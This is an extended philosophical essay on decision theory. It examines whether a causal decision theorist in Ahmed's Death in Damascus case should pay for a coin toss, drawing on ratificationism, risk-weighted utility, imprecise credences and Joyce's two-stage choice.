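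Egan rejected lexical ratificationism because of a case of this kind from Anil Gupta. Most cigar smokers have a medical condition that makes cigarettes better for them than cigars, and not smoking much worse than either. Most cigarette smokers would likewise be better off smoking cigars and worse off not smoking. Non-smokers do best by not smoking. Only not smoking is ratifiable, but someone torn between cigars and cigarettes seems to have every reason to smoke one or the other.

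*Problems for Decision Theories* defends the rule against Gupta's case. It holds that only your final decision is evidence about your condition, not an earlier leaning towards cigars. So if you decide not to smoke because of the rule, you probably don't have either condition, and not smoking is probably best for you. In the same way, a man who follows the rule to the monastery should conclude that Death has both cities covered, so the coin would have cost him 0.1 without saving him.

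Skyrms proves this more generally. If the agent's credences in the states, conditional on her acts, change continuously as she deliberates, then an act that stays ratifiable until she is certain of doing it has the highest U when she becomes certain. So the man at the monastery has not made a mistake by CDT's standard.

But this defence seems inconsistent with the rule's case for buying the coin. Under the rule, the man should buy the coin when the monastery is not available, because he can expect 4.9 if he buys it and 0 if he goes to a city. If that is a good reason, it is hard to see why expecting 4.9 from the coin and 1 from the monastery is no reason to prefer the coin.

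According to the post, Egan answered that a decision theory should also tell us when to criticise other people's choices. It would be bizarre to tell a cigar smoker that she should have abstained, when she probably has a condition that would have made abstaining harmful, or to tell a man who bought the coin that he should have gone to the monastery. The post accepts that nobody can give such third-person advice until the person has chosen, and defends lexical ratificationism only as advice to oneself. This concedes a lot, since a bystander who knows how Death works would want to tell the man to buy the coin.

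### Whether the fallback keeps CDT's reasons

Wolfgang Schwarz's post *Back to ratificationism?* (2014) shows by example what a causal decision theorist gives up by falling back on EDT. You may open a black box or a white box. If a nearly perfect predictor expected you to open the black box, she put $2 in the black box and $1,000,000 in the white box. If she expected you to open the white box, she put $1,000 in the black box and $1 in the white box. Neither choice is ratifiable. EDT recommends the black box, because $2 is better than $1.

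As the agent reaches for the black box, she knows that the white one contains a million dollars, that her choice doesn't affect the contents, and that anyone who had looked inside would tell her to open the white one. Schwarz thinks opening the black box is just as irrational as taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, though he thinks deciding on the white box would be irrational too. Egan's rule recommends the black box. The smallest-shortfall rule recommends the white one, where the agent gets $1 and misses out on $999, instead of missing out on $999,998 with the black box.

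The man with the coin also chooses an act he thinks is worse than an available alternative, but he loses only 0.1 by it and doesn't know which city is safe. This makes the fallback's recommendation unusually easy to accept. It is harder to accept in Soares and Levinstein's Death on Olympus, where climbing the mountain is worse than going to either city wherever Death is. No act is ratifiable there, and both rules recommend the climb. Its EDT value is 500 and its shortfall is 500, while either city has an EDT value of 0 and a shortfall of 1,000.

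A defender of Egan's rule can reply that it departs from CDT only where CDT's reasons give no stable answer. In Newcomb's problem the answer is stable, so the agent takes both boxes. This answers the charge that the rule is simply EDT, but it overstates how unstable CDT's advice is. The city CDT recommends depends on the man's *q* and changes as he deliberates, but CDT always advises against buying the coin, because at every *q* going to one of the cities is better. The fallback therefore overrules the one stable part of CDT's advice.

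But the man has to go to a city to follow that advice, and each city fails Jeffrey's test by far more than the coin does. He would regret choosing any of the three acts, so he needs some way to choose among them. The defender's reply explains why CDT needs a further rule here, but not why that rule should use EDT's values.

### Mixed acts that are ratifiable

The man needs no fallback if he can mix for free and Death cannot foresee the result. Harper assumes that the man's credences conditional on a mixed act are a mixture, at the same odds, of his credences conditional on each direct choice. If he has decided on even odds, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Each city is then worth 5, as is the mixed act, so the mixed act is ratifiable. Uneven odds are not ratifiable. For example, if he had decided on a 60 per cent chance of staying, Aleppo would be worth 6 and his mixed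 act only 4.8.

The coin now has a ratifiable competitor that is worth 0.1 more. Harper's rule recommends the mixed act, and so does Egan's, because its fallback never applies. The monastery is still ratifiable, but the man can expect 5 if he mixes and 1 if he goes there. If he chooses among ratifiable acts by those figures, he will mix. If he uses his current U, as Harper recommends, he will also mix unless he starts out at least 80 per cent sure that Death has both cities covered. In Skyrms's example with the shells, the ratifiable mixed act is to take the second shell with probability 2/3 and the third with probability 1/3, which is worth about $73.

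Schwarz suggests that such options may always be available. He argues that agents choose between decisions, not overt acts. A man who decides to go to Aleppo still has to hire a horse and pack, and he may never arrive, so he should evaluate *deciding* to go. If states of decision are options, it is natural to count states of indecision as options too, and these work like mixed acts. Schwarz finds this result attractive enough to count as a further argument for his view of options. He isn't entirely convinced, however, and asks what an agent should do if indecision is severely punished.

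Ahmed's Death creates a similar difficulty without punishing anyone. If he foresees the result of a fraction *t* of free mixed acts, mixing at even odds is worth 5(1 − *t*), as before, while each city is still worth 5 if we suppose that the man has decided to mix. The mixed act is therefore worth 5*t* less than either city, and it is ratifiable only if *t* is 0. Skyrms makes the same general point in a note, warning that randomizing might be costly, or that the predictor might foresee the attempt or its outcome, so we aren't entitled to assume that a ratifiable act exists.

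With a fee of 0.1, the free mixed act has a larger shortfall than the merchant's coin when *t* is above 0.02, which is also the threshold for EDT. In Ahmed's case, *t* is 1 and the free mixed act has a shortfall of 5.

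## Whether caring about chance or risk justifies the fee

The coin's value under CDT has so far been 5 − *d*, however the man deliberates. A causal decision theorist could question that number instead of the rule for choosing. When *q* is one half, the two cities and a free coin are each worth 5 under CDT. But the coin gives the man a one-half *chance* of survival wherever Death is, where a chance is an objective probability that doesn't depend on his beliefs. If he rides to Aleppo, his chance is either 1 or 0, and he doesn't know which.

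| Chance of survival | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1 | 0 |
| Use the coin | ½ | ½ |

At *q* = ½, all three rows average one half. Standard CDT ranks options only by their average, so it does not distinguish a known half chance of survival from an even chance of being safe or doomed. Someone who cares about that difference might have a reason to pay the fee.

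### Chances in the causal formula

Some versions of CDT already mention chances. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow sorts them by how much they assume is settled about what would happen if the agent acted. Gibbard and Harper assume that there is always a fact about which outcome an act would lead to, while Lewis and Skyrms assume only a fact about what the chance of each outcome would be.

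The weaker assumption helps with coins that nobody has tossed. Gallow imagines an offer to pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, you should have no credence in "if I bet, I would lose $99" and none in "if I bet, I would lose $100". Gibbard and Harper's formula then values this terrible bet at 0, the same as declining it. By the same reasoning it would value the merchant's coin at 0 whatever the fee. Lewis and Skyrms avoid this by putting the chances into the formula:

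$$U(a)=\sum_K P(K)\sum_o ch_K(o\text{ if }a)\,u(o)$$

*K* is a dependency hypothesis, and *ch* is the chance that the outcome *o* would have, according to *K*, if the agent did *a*. In Damascus there are two hypotheses, one for each place Death might be. Under both, the coin has a half chance of yielding a utility of 10 − *d* and a half chance of yielding −*d*, so its expected utility is again 5 − *d*. Lewis and Skyrms describe the hypotheses differently. Gallow proves that their theories still give the same expected utilities if one set of hypotheses divides the other more finely, both sets fix the chances, and the agent has no advance news of how chance processes turn out. Both theories use chances only to weight the utilities of outcomes.

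Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, proposes using a different kind of chance in the formula. The paper revives an idea from his 1982 correspondence with Lewis, which Howard Sobel had suggested earlier. An ordinary chance depends only on what has happened up to the time of choice, whereas a *centred* chance also depends on what happens afterwards. Roughly, it is what the ordinary chance becomes once everything relevant has happened. If you decline a bet on heads, and the coin is tossed anyway and lands heads, your centred chance of winning if you had bet is 1, although the ordinary chance was one half when you declined.

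If the merchant tosses his coin whatever the man decides, using centred chances gives Ahmed's four-state table again. If Death is in Damascus, the centred chance that the coin would save the man is 1 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The man doesn't know which of the four states he is in, so he still expects a chance of one half, and the coin is still worth 5 − *d*. Rabinowicz holds that the expected centred chance equals the expected ordinary chance in all normal cases. Centring works against anyone who wants to value the coin for its known chance of one half, because it replaces that half with an unknown 0 or 1, like the chances in the other two rows.

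Using centred rather than ordinary chances changes what an agent should do only if the agent has foreknowledge of a chance process. In an example from Lewis's letters, a soldier learns from a trustworthy source in the future that he will survive a battle, and wonders whether to buy armour. Rabinowicz values survival at 100 and the cost of the armour at 10, and sets the ordinary chance of survival at 2/3 with armour and 1/3 without. On ordinary chances, the soldier should always buy it. On centred chances, he should buy it only if his credence that he will buy it is above 13/30, because he knows that whatever he actually does will turn out well. Lewis had no idea what the soldier should do. The man in Damascus has no such news about the merchant's coin, so centring doesn't change what he should do.

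Price (2011) makes a more radical proposal in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. Lewis allowed that someone with a reliable crystal ball may let it override the known chances when she forms her credences. Price argues that this is hard to reconcile with Lewis's own causal decision theory, and suggests treating causation as strange in such cases, so that what counts as causal dependence follows the agent's evidence about what goes with her acts. If Ahmed's Death is supernatural enough for this to apply, going to Aleppo has an expected chance of survival of only 0.01, and the man should pay up to 4.9 for the coin. But Price also recommends taking only one box in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem, which few causal decision theorists would accept in order to justify paying for the coin.

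### Valuing a known half chance at 6

Under the formula, the man can care about chances for their own sake, because Lewis assigns values to whole possible worlds, and a world includes facts about chances as well as about who lives and dies. Suppose a known half chance of survival is worth 6 to him instead of 5. The coin is then worth 6 − *d* wherever Death is, while the cities are still worth 10*q* and 10(1 − *q*). At *q* = ½, he will pay up to 1.

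With the usual fee of 0.1, the coin is worth 5.9, so it has the highest expected utility whenever *q* is between 0.41 and 0.59, and outside that range one of the cities does. But the man's deliberation no longer ends in a tie between the cities, because at the tie each city is worth 5, which is less than the coin. If Death picks a city at random for people he expects to use the coin, the only deliberational equilibrium is for the man to be certain that he will buy it. Under the Darwin rule, starting from the same credences as before (0.2 for Aleppo, 0.5 for Damascus and 0.3 for the coin), his credence that he will buy it rises to 0.37 after one step and 0.41 after two, and keeps rising towards 1.

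The coin is also ratifiable, because once he has decided on it, each city is worth 5 to him and the coin 5.9. This depends on where Death waits for coin users. If Death waits in Damascus for 60 per cent of them, a man who has decided on the coin rates Aleppo at 6 and would rather go there. If Death always waits in Damascus for them, the equilibrium is a credence of 0.59 that he will use the coin and 0.41 that he will go to Aleppo.

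This man buys the coin without giving up any part of CDT. He has changed his desires instead. One way to get an average of 6 is to value survival after a fair chance at 11 and death after a fair chance at 1. Zollman considers this move for a traveller who enjoys leaving her plans to a coin, and points out that the coin then gives her outcomes she couldn't otherwise have, rather than a mix of the original options. For the same reason, Ahmed's proof doesn't apply to the man.

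It isn't obviously irrational to care about having had a fair chance, but Ahmed doesn't say that the man in his story cares about this. He wants to live and would rather keep his money, and it still seems that he should pay.

There is also reason to doubt that a known half chance is worth more than an even bet on a chance of 1 or 0. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) argues that at the tie, using the coin instead of going to Aleppo either lowers the man's chance of dying from 1 to a half or raises it from 0 to a half. Since the man thinks these are equally likely, Solomon finds it plausible that he should be indifferent between the coin and Aleppo, even if he dislikes risk.

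### Preparing for the worst value of *q*

The proof also assumes that the man has a single value of *q*. His beliefs may not be that precise, especially since *q* depends on what he expects to do and he keeps changing his mind. Zollman describes a traveller with a similar problem. Her flight is late 20 per cent of the time overall and up to 70 per cent of the time in weather like tomorrow's, and she has no good way to settle on a figure in between. Some philosophers would represent her beliefs by the whole range. They then need a rule for acting on it, and a popular one is to choose the act whose lowest expected utility is highest.

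Suppose the man's range for *q* is 0.3 to 0.7.

| | At *q* = 0.3 | At *q* = 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Stay in Damascus | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Use the coin | 5 − *d* | 5 − *d* | 5 − *d* |

He will pay up to 2 for the coin. Ahmed's proof still holds at each value of *q*, since staying beats the coin at 0.3 and leaving beats it at 0.7. But neither staying nor leaving beats the coin at every value, and the rule compares each act's own worst case.

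He will pay less for the coin if his range for *q* is not centered on 0.5. If *q* is between 0.3 and 0.6, staying is worth at least 4 and he will pay no more than 1. If it is between 0.6 and 0.8, going to Aleppo is worth at least 6 and he would refuse even a free coin.

He might stop being willing to pay once he decides to buy the coin. If he knows that Death picks a city at random for coin users, then deciding on the coin shrinks his range of probabilities for each city to exactly one half. Each city is then worth 5 and the coin 4.9, so he has a reason to change his mind. He can settle on the coin only if he is also unsure where Death waits for people who use it. It is odd for his willingness to pay to depend on this, because the coin saves half its users wherever Death waits.

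### Risk aversion and the Frustrater

We could also suppose that the man is averse to risk. Expected utility theory can usually explain risk aversion without any new rule. Most people would refuse to stake €100,000 on a fair coin to win €200,000, because losing the money would hurt them more than winning would help. But the man's utilities are already supposed to include how much each outcome would hurt or help him, so to justify the fee he needs to be averse to risk in the utilities themselves.

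Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory allows this. You list an act's possible outcomes from worst to best, and start with the utility of the worst. Then, for each step up the list, you add the improvement multiplied by a *weighted* probability of getting at least that much. If *f* is the weighting function, an act with only two outcomes is worth

$$u(\text{worst})+f(p)\,\big(u(\text{best})-u(\text{worst})\big)$$

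where *p* is the probability of the better one. With *f*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. With *f*(*p*) = *p*², better outcomes count for less unless they are certain.

Solomon illustrates this with a lottery of the kind Maurice Allais made famous. The gamble pays nothing on ticket 1, 2 on tickets 2 to 11, and 1 on tickets 12 to 100. Its ordinary expected utility is 1.09, but under *p*² it is worth 0.9901, so the agent would rather have 1 for certain. If both options lose their prizes on tickets 12 to 100, the gamble is worth 0.02 and the safer option 0.0121, so she prefers the gamble. Many people have this pair of preferences, and no ordinary expected utility calculation can produce it.

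Solomon uses the theory to defend CDT against the Frustrater, a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. You may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in box B if he expected you to take A, $100 in box A if he expected you to take B, and $50 in each if he expected you to take the envelope. Spencer and Wells think you should take the envelope. CDT never recommends the envelope, for the same reason it never recommends the coin. The boxes always contain $100 between them, so one of them has an expected value of at least $50.

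The envelope pays a certain $40, whereas the boxes are risky. Suppose your credence is one half that the predictor expected you to take the envelope, and one quarter for each box. A box is then worth $50 under plain CDT but $31.25 under the risk function *p*², so a risk-averse causal decision theorist takes the envelope. If she deliberates to equilibrium with a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, Solomon calculates that she finds all three options equally good and has a credence of about 0.85 that she will take the envelope. But she will prefer a box if she is sure enough that the predictor expected the envelope, and Solomon thinks a causal decision theorist should accept this.

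James Joyce has claimed that the Frustrater is equivalent to Ahmed's case. The proofs are the same, with the $10 difference between the envelope and half the money in place of the fee. Solomon replies that the two cases differ in risk, since the man who buys the coin may still die. If we treat the toss and Death's location as one gamble, the coin gives him a one-half chance of surviving and is worth 10 × (½)² − *d*, or 2.5 − *d*. At *q* = ½ each city is worth 2.5, so he will pay nothing for the coin.

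Solomon leaves the fee aside and concludes that a risk-averse agent will be indifferent between the three options. This is right at *q* = ½, but at *q* = 0.7, going to Aleppo is worth 4.9 under *p*² and a free coin still only 2.5. No weighting function that gives more weight to higher probabilities can justify the fee. There are only two outcomes apart from the fee, so every such function ranks the acts by their probability of survival, and one of the cities always offers at least the coin's one-half chance.

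The man gets a different answer if he evaluates each location first. The coin is then worth 5 − *d* whether Death is in Aleppo or Damascus, so he counts it as worth 5 − *d* for certain. The cities are still risky and worth 2.5 each, so he will now pay up to 2.5. With a fee of 0.1, he in effect treats the coin as a guaranteed 4.9 and buys it whenever *q* is between 0.3 and 0.7.

To get this result he has to value the toss at its plain average of 5 and apply the risk weighting only to Death's location. If he weights the toss as well, the coin is worth 2.5 − *d* wherever Death is, and he refuses it. He also refuses if he considers the toss first, because heads sends him to Aleppo and tails keeps him in Damascus, and at *q* = ½ each city is worth only 2.5 to him. So he pays only if he minds not knowing where Death is but doesn't mind the uncertainty of the toss, whereas someone who simply disliked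 risk would mind both.

Solomon's defence would work if the merchant sold something safe, such as guaranteed survival in exchange for half the man's remaining years, at a total value of 4.9. A risk-averse man at *q* = ½ would accept, and that case would be like the Frustrater. Solomon is pleased that risk aversion doesn't explain the coin's appeal, because he would be suspicious of an explanation that covered every objection to CDT. But this leaves the causal decision theorist with no reason to pay for an ordinary toss.

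### A Death who made no prediction

In Ahmed's case the coin seems worth the fee because Death can foresee everything else the man might do. To test whether the three departures from standard CDT recommend paying for that reason, we can remove the prediction. Suppose Death chose his city yesterday by tossing a fair coin of his own. The man knows this, so his *q* is one half and stays there whatever he decides. He has an even chance of surviving if he just goes to Aleppo, so it would be silly to pay the merchant for another even chance. EDT likewise gives a break-even fee of 0, because Death would find him about half the time either way.

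The next table gives the most that each agent would pay. For the agents with a single credence, *q* is one half.

| | Ahmed's Death | Death tossed a fair coin | Death tossed a coin with a bias somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values a known half chance at 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst case over a range of *q* | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Risk-averse, one gamble | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk-averse, location first | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
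| EDT, with *r* = 0.99 in Ahmed's case | 4.9 | 0 | 0 |

The man who values a known half chance at 6 pays just as much for the coin when nobody has predicted his choice. He might object that Death's toss already gave him a known half chance, so he doesn't need to buy one. Rabinowicz, following Lewis, lets chances change over time, and before Death's toss the man's chance of survival in either city was one half. If that past chance is enough, he can go straight to Aleppo without paying. But suppose Death had instead gone to whichever city came first in an old tax register that the man has never seen. The man still doesn't know where Death is, and Death still hasn't predicted anything, but no toss has given the man a half chance, so he again pays up to 1 for the coin.

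The man who evaluates locations first does even worse on this test. Death's coin and the merchant's coin are both fair, yet he will give up a quarter of the value of his life to have his survival depend on both coins rather than on Death's alone.

The worst-case agent passes the test as I have described it, because the fair toss gives him a precise *q*. But he fails if Death's coin has an unknown bias, even though that Death hasn't predicted him either. And he pays nothing if he faces Ahmed's Death with a *q* of exactly one half, because he will pay only to avoid unknown odds.

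### After the coin has landed

Zollman raises a general problem for anyone who strictly prefers a mixed act to the acts it mixes. Once the coin has landed, she has to do one of those acts, and she ranked it below the toss. In Zollman's example, the traveller asks a friend to flip a coin and book one flight or the other. When the friend announces heads, the traveller is worse off by her own ranking. She would have preferred not to hear the result, and would like the friend to toss again.

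The worst-case agent in Damascus has this problem if he is still unsure where Death waits for coin users. Before the toss he valued the coin at 4.9. If it lands heads, he has to ride to Aleppo, where his worst case is 3. He will then pay up to 2 for a second coin, and the same again for a third. The man who evaluates locations first has a similar reason to keep buying, since Aleppo is worth only 2.5 to him once he knows he is going there.

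The man who values a known half chance at 6 also keeps buying if he values facing that chance *now*, because he loses it when the coin lands and has to pay to get it back. If he values *having had* a fair chance, he keeps that after the toss and can go to Aleppo without paying again. Zollman discusses a father who flips a coin to decide between his daughter's softball game and his son's concert. If the father cares only that the children's chances are equal now, he should want to flip again as soon as he sees the result. If it is enough that they had equal chances before the flip, he can accept the result.

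Someone who buys the coin because Death can't predict it has no reason to toss it again. Death can't revise his entry, so a second toss would cost the buyer another 0.1 without improving his prospects.

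## Deciding about the coin first and the city later

A man who turns the merchant away may be setting off for a particular city, or he may still have to decide where to go. James Joyce thinks CDT should treat these two refusals differently. His chapter *Deliberation and Stability in Newcomb Problems and Pseudo-Newcomb Problems*, in Ahmed's collection *Newcomb's Problem* (2018), defends the theory. According to Spencer's review of the book, also titled *Newcomb's Problem*, the chapter's two main claims are that rationality requires an agent to reach a kind of equilibrium and that CDT never errs in what it recommends to an agent who has reached it. Ahmed's coin seems to be a counterexample to the second claim. Joyce answers it without changing CDT's formula or what the man wants.

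### Joyce's two problems

In *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, Gallow explains Joyce's reply with a story about poison. You must drink one of two vials. A predictor who is right 60 per cent of the time has poisoned the one she expected you to choose. You can pay a pittance to let a coin decide, and she can't predict how it will land. If she expected you to use the coin, she tossed her own coin to decide which vial to poison.

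Joyce distinguishes between choosing among the left vial, the right vial and the coin all at once, and first choosing only whether to use the coin, then picking a vial later if you decline it. For the man in Damascus, the first is a *single choice* between Aleppo, Damascus and the coin. The second is a *two-stage choice* in which he decides tonight whether to use the coin and, if he declines it, picks a city in the morning.

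According to Joyce, an agent who follows CDT rightly refuses the coin in the single choice and pays for it in the two-stage choice. He suggests that people who think it obvious that the man should pay are confusing the two choices.

Ahmed's proof requires the man to be choosing a city when he turns down the coin. The story makes this easy to miss because the merchant turns up the day before the appointment, so readers can naturally imagine that a man who says no is still in Damascus with no idea where to go.

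### What declining is worth the night before

Suppose for now that Death writes down the city he expects the man to choose if he has no coin, whether or not Death expects him to buy one. Tonight the man has no more control over which city he will pick tomorrow than over what Death has written, so both belong among the states of the world for tonight's decision. The next table gives the man's credences in the four combinations when Death is right 60 per cent of the time and the man has no idea which city he would pick.

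| | Credence | Go to Aleppo | Stay in Damascus | Decline, pick later | Coin, with *d* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in Aleppo, man would pick Aleppo | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Death in Damascus, man would pick Damascus | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Death in Aleppo, man would pick Damascus | 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4.9 |
| Death in Damascus, man would pick Aleppo | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4.9 |
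| Expected utility | | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.9 |

The coin ranks last when he chooses among it and the two cities in a single choice, but in the two-stage choice he compares only the last two columns, and there the coin scores 0.9 higher.

In general, declining saves him only if Death has failed to foresee his pick, so

$$U(\text{decline})=10(1-r)$$

and he should pay any fee below 10(*r* − ½). That is up to 5 if Death is always right, and up to 1 if *r* is 0.6. These are the same break-even fees as EDT's, but he has reached them with CDT's formula.

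A principle from Joyce's talk *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009) explains how. CDT tells agents to choose acts that causally promote good outcomes, even if those acts indicate bad outcomes that they don't cause. Going to Aleppo only indicates that Death is there, but declining the coin *causes* the man's city to be picked by a process that Death can foresee. He would reason the same way if a guide were going to choose the city for him and Death could predict the guide. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), which makes a separate argument that sellers can profit from people who follow CDT, likewise has its buyer treat tomorrow's decision like any other random variable.

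The calculation changes if Death also predicts purchases and goes to a random city when he expects one, as the poisoner does in Gallow's story. A man who is sure he will buy then thinks there is no connection between Death's city and the one he would have picked. Declining looks worth 5 to him, which is more than 4.9. If *c* is his credence that he will buy, and Death always foresees whether he buys,

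$$U(\text{decline})=5c+10(1-r)(1-c)$$

With *r* at 0.6 this comes to 4 + *c*, so declining ties with the coin when *c* is 0.9. If Death is always right about the city too, they tie at 0.98. The two-stage choice is now itself unstable, and deliberation settles at the tie, where he may buy the coin but doesn't have to. The highest fee he might pay is still 10(*r* − ½). But for CDT to *require* the purchase, as Joyce's reply suggests it does, Death's entry has to match the city the man would have picked, even when Death foresees that he will buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid a similar complication by stipulating that their seller does not try to predict whether the buyer will pay to opt out.

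### How a pick ends deliberation

In the single choice, the man deliberates until the two cities tie at 5. It is hard to see how he could then go anywhere, because choosing either city for a reason gives him a reason to go to the other. Joyce's solution is for the man to stop choosing and *pick*, irrevocably, by a process that ignores differences in utility. Joyce refers to Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either, and he calls picking "inherently arational". Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, similarly describes picking as a causal process, unrelated to reasons, that the agent has to fall back on when reasons fail to single out an option.

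The man needs more from this tie-breaking process than the donkey does. If the donkey leans towards the left-hand pile, the hay there gets no worse, so any small push will break its tie. But as soon as the man leans towards Aleppo, Aleppo looks worse to him. If the process responded to this change, it would turn him back. It therefore has to stay unaffected by utilities after the tie is broken, which is why Joyce makes the pick irrevocable. At the start, however, utilities must have some influence, because the process has to select from the two cities and leave out the coin. Deliberation therefore has to narrow the options to the cities before picking begins.

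In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) offer their agent, Carl, a truly random coin for a dollar after he has settled on his beliefs. Without the coin, Carl would break the tie between the cities by a pseudo-random process that Death can foresee. But in Joyce's model he evaluates his options as if that process had nothing to do with where Death is. He therefore calculates that it is as good as the coin and keeps his dollar, even though he believes that Death will be wherever he ends up. Yudkowsky and Soares count this mismatch between what Carl believes and how he calculates as evidence against CDT.

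### Gallow's objection

Gallow calls himself a lapsed causal decision theorist and says he wanted Joyce's defence to succeed. He does not mind if CDT treats a sequence of choices differently from a single choice, but he objects to the reason for doing so in this case.

In the two-stage choice, the man sees that tomorrow's pick will probably take him to Death, so he pays to avoid it. In the single choice, he deliberates until the cities tie, then lets the same sort of process pick one. While he deliberates, that pick is also in the future, though nearer, and it is just as likely to take him to Death. Gallow can't see why the man should consider this risk in the first case and ignore it in the second.

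Gallow illustrates the problem with a dialogue between an agent at the tie and Joyce's version of CDT. When told to pick, the agent objects that picking wasn't one of his options, and that he should have rejected it if it had been. The theory agrees that he must never choose to leave the matter to a later pick, but it still permits him to pick now, because either option he might pick is permissible. Gallow finds this advice hard to make sense of.

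The earlier table shows where the difficulty comes from. Each city is worth 5, but the man can expect only 4 from whichever he picks, because most of each city's value comes from a case in which he would pick the other. Aleppo gets 3 of its 5 from the second row, where he would pick Damascus, and Damascus gets 3 of its 5 from the first row, where he would pick Aleppo.

### What Joyce can answer

Joyce's best answer is that the man controls different things in the two problems. Wolfgang Schwarz develops this idea in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a post about other puzzles from Ahmed's 2014 book. In one of them, Newcomb Insurance, a transparent box is empty, and a closed box contains $100 if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only the closed box. After choosing your boxes, you must bet on whether she predicted your choice correctly. If you bet that she did,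 you win $25 or lose $75. If you bet that she didn't, you win $75 or lose $25.

If you choose your boxes and your bet at once, CDT rules out betting that the predictor was right. Whatever she predicted, taking one box and betting on her pays $50 less than taking both and betting against her, and taking both and betting on her pays $50 less than taking one and betting against her. But if you decide on your boxes first and bet afterwards, you are confident by the time you bet that she was right, so CDT recommends betting on her. Your desires and your beliefs about the world may be the same at both stages. Schwarz argues that CDT can still treat the two versions differently, because you directly control only what you do now and should treat your own future acts like those of another person.

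On this view, going to Aleppo isn't an option for the man tonight if he is going to pick a city tomorrow. In the single choice, going to Aleppo is an option, and he should value it by what it would bring about. He controls where he goes even if he picks a city without any reason, just as a shopper who picks one of two identical tins without any reason could have taken the other.

This answers the charge that Joyce is inconsistent, but it doesn't fully answer Gallow. Joyce requires the man to reach the tie before he acts, and at the tie his reasons can't settle which city he goes to. If he can get to a city only by letting a process that ignores his reasons pick one, then arguably his real options are to let that process pick or to use the coin. The single choice would then be a two-stage choice with a very short wait, and CDT would recommend paying.

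To resist this, Joyce has to keep both cities on the list of options even though the man cannot rationally prefer either. This seems defensible, since nothing prevents him from going to either one. Adding "hand over to a pick" as a fourth option then doesn't strengthen the case for buying the coin, because each city is still worth 5, while the coin is worth 4.9 and handing over is worth 4. Gallow's objection therefore supports buying the coin only if handing over is the man's only way of going to a city.

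It has less force against Armendt, who lets the man act before reaching the tie, so the man may not need to pick.

Joyce's explanation of why we want the man to pay is weaker than his account of what CDT recommends. Gallow says he is unsure about the explanation but doesn't argue against it. We can test it with a case that has no later pick. Suppose the merchant stands where the road divides, and the man must at once take the left fork to Aleppo, take the right fork back to Damascus, or let the coin decide. Nearly everyone who takes a fork directly still dies, and half of those who use the coin survive. If people wanted the man to pay only because they were imagining a later pick, they should lose that inclination here, but it seems just as strong as before.

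Lu also thinks that people confuse two problems, but he divides them differently. His examples are penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99 per cent of them. You have a gadget that randomizes the direction of your kick but leaves you with a small scar. In the first case the goalkeeper reads your movements as you kick, so the gadget would ruin his prediction. In the second he decides which way to dive as you step onto the pitch, and then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks you should use the gadget only in the first case, and that people who think the man should buy the coin are treating Death like the first goalkeeper. But in Joyce's two-stage choice Death made his entry weeks ago, and CDT still recommends the coin. So we can't conclude that paying is pointless just because the entry is already in the book. It also matters whether the man is choosing a city now or leaving that choice for later.

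### Selling the coin back

The difference between tonight and tomorrow causes trouble if the man can change his mind. Suppose Death's reliability is 0.99 and the man buys the coin tonight for 0.1. In the morning, before the toss, the merchant offers to buy the coin back for 0.05.

The man has already paid the fee, so keeping the coin is worth 4.9. If he returns it and goes straight to the better city, he can expect at least 5 − 0.1 + 0.05, or 4.95, so he returns it. This is Ahmed's original problem with the refund in place of the fee, because keeping the coin means giving up 0.05 to toss it. The proof holds for any value of his *q* and any refund, however small.

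He then picks a city, and Death, who can foresee everything except the toss, is almost certainly there. Seen from the night before, the three ways the evening could turn out have these expected payoffs:

| | *r* = 0.99 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Declines the coin and picks a city | 0.1 | 4 |
| Buys the coin, returns it and picks a city | 0.05 | 3.95 |
| Buys the coin and uses it | 4.9 | 4.9 |

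If the man doesn't foresee the refund, he buys the coin because he expects to end up in the bottom row. He ends up in the middle row instead, and has paid 0.05 without gaining anything.

If he does foresee it, he knows tonight that he would return the coin. Buying would then lead to the middle row and declining to the top row, so he declines. Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly point out that a buyer who can pay to reverse his purchase may not buy if he expects to reverse it. The man still thinks using the coin would be worth 4.9, but because someone will offer him 0.05 in the morning, he has to settle for a prospect worth 0.1.

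The refund makes no difference if the purchase binds him. He might hire a camel driver tonight to toss the coin and take him to the city it selects. Buying the coin now leads to the bottom row, so he buys it, and with *r* at 0.99 he would pay up to 4.8 more for the driver. In the morning he will wish he hadn't hired the driver, because he could then have returned the coin and gone to a city himself. He would offer the driver a little under 0.05 to let him go.

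Even if nobody offers a refund, the man needs something to commit him to using the coin. Once he has paid, the coin is in effect free, and even a free coin is never worth more than the better city. So if he has to wait until morning to use the coin, CDT never requires him to toss it. Joyce's verdict on the two-stage choice therefore depends on the man using the coin as soon as he chooses it or being unable to back out. A follower of EDT doesn't need to bind herself. In the morning she values keeping the coin at 4.9 and returning it at only 0.05, so she would keep it unless the refund was more than 4.9.

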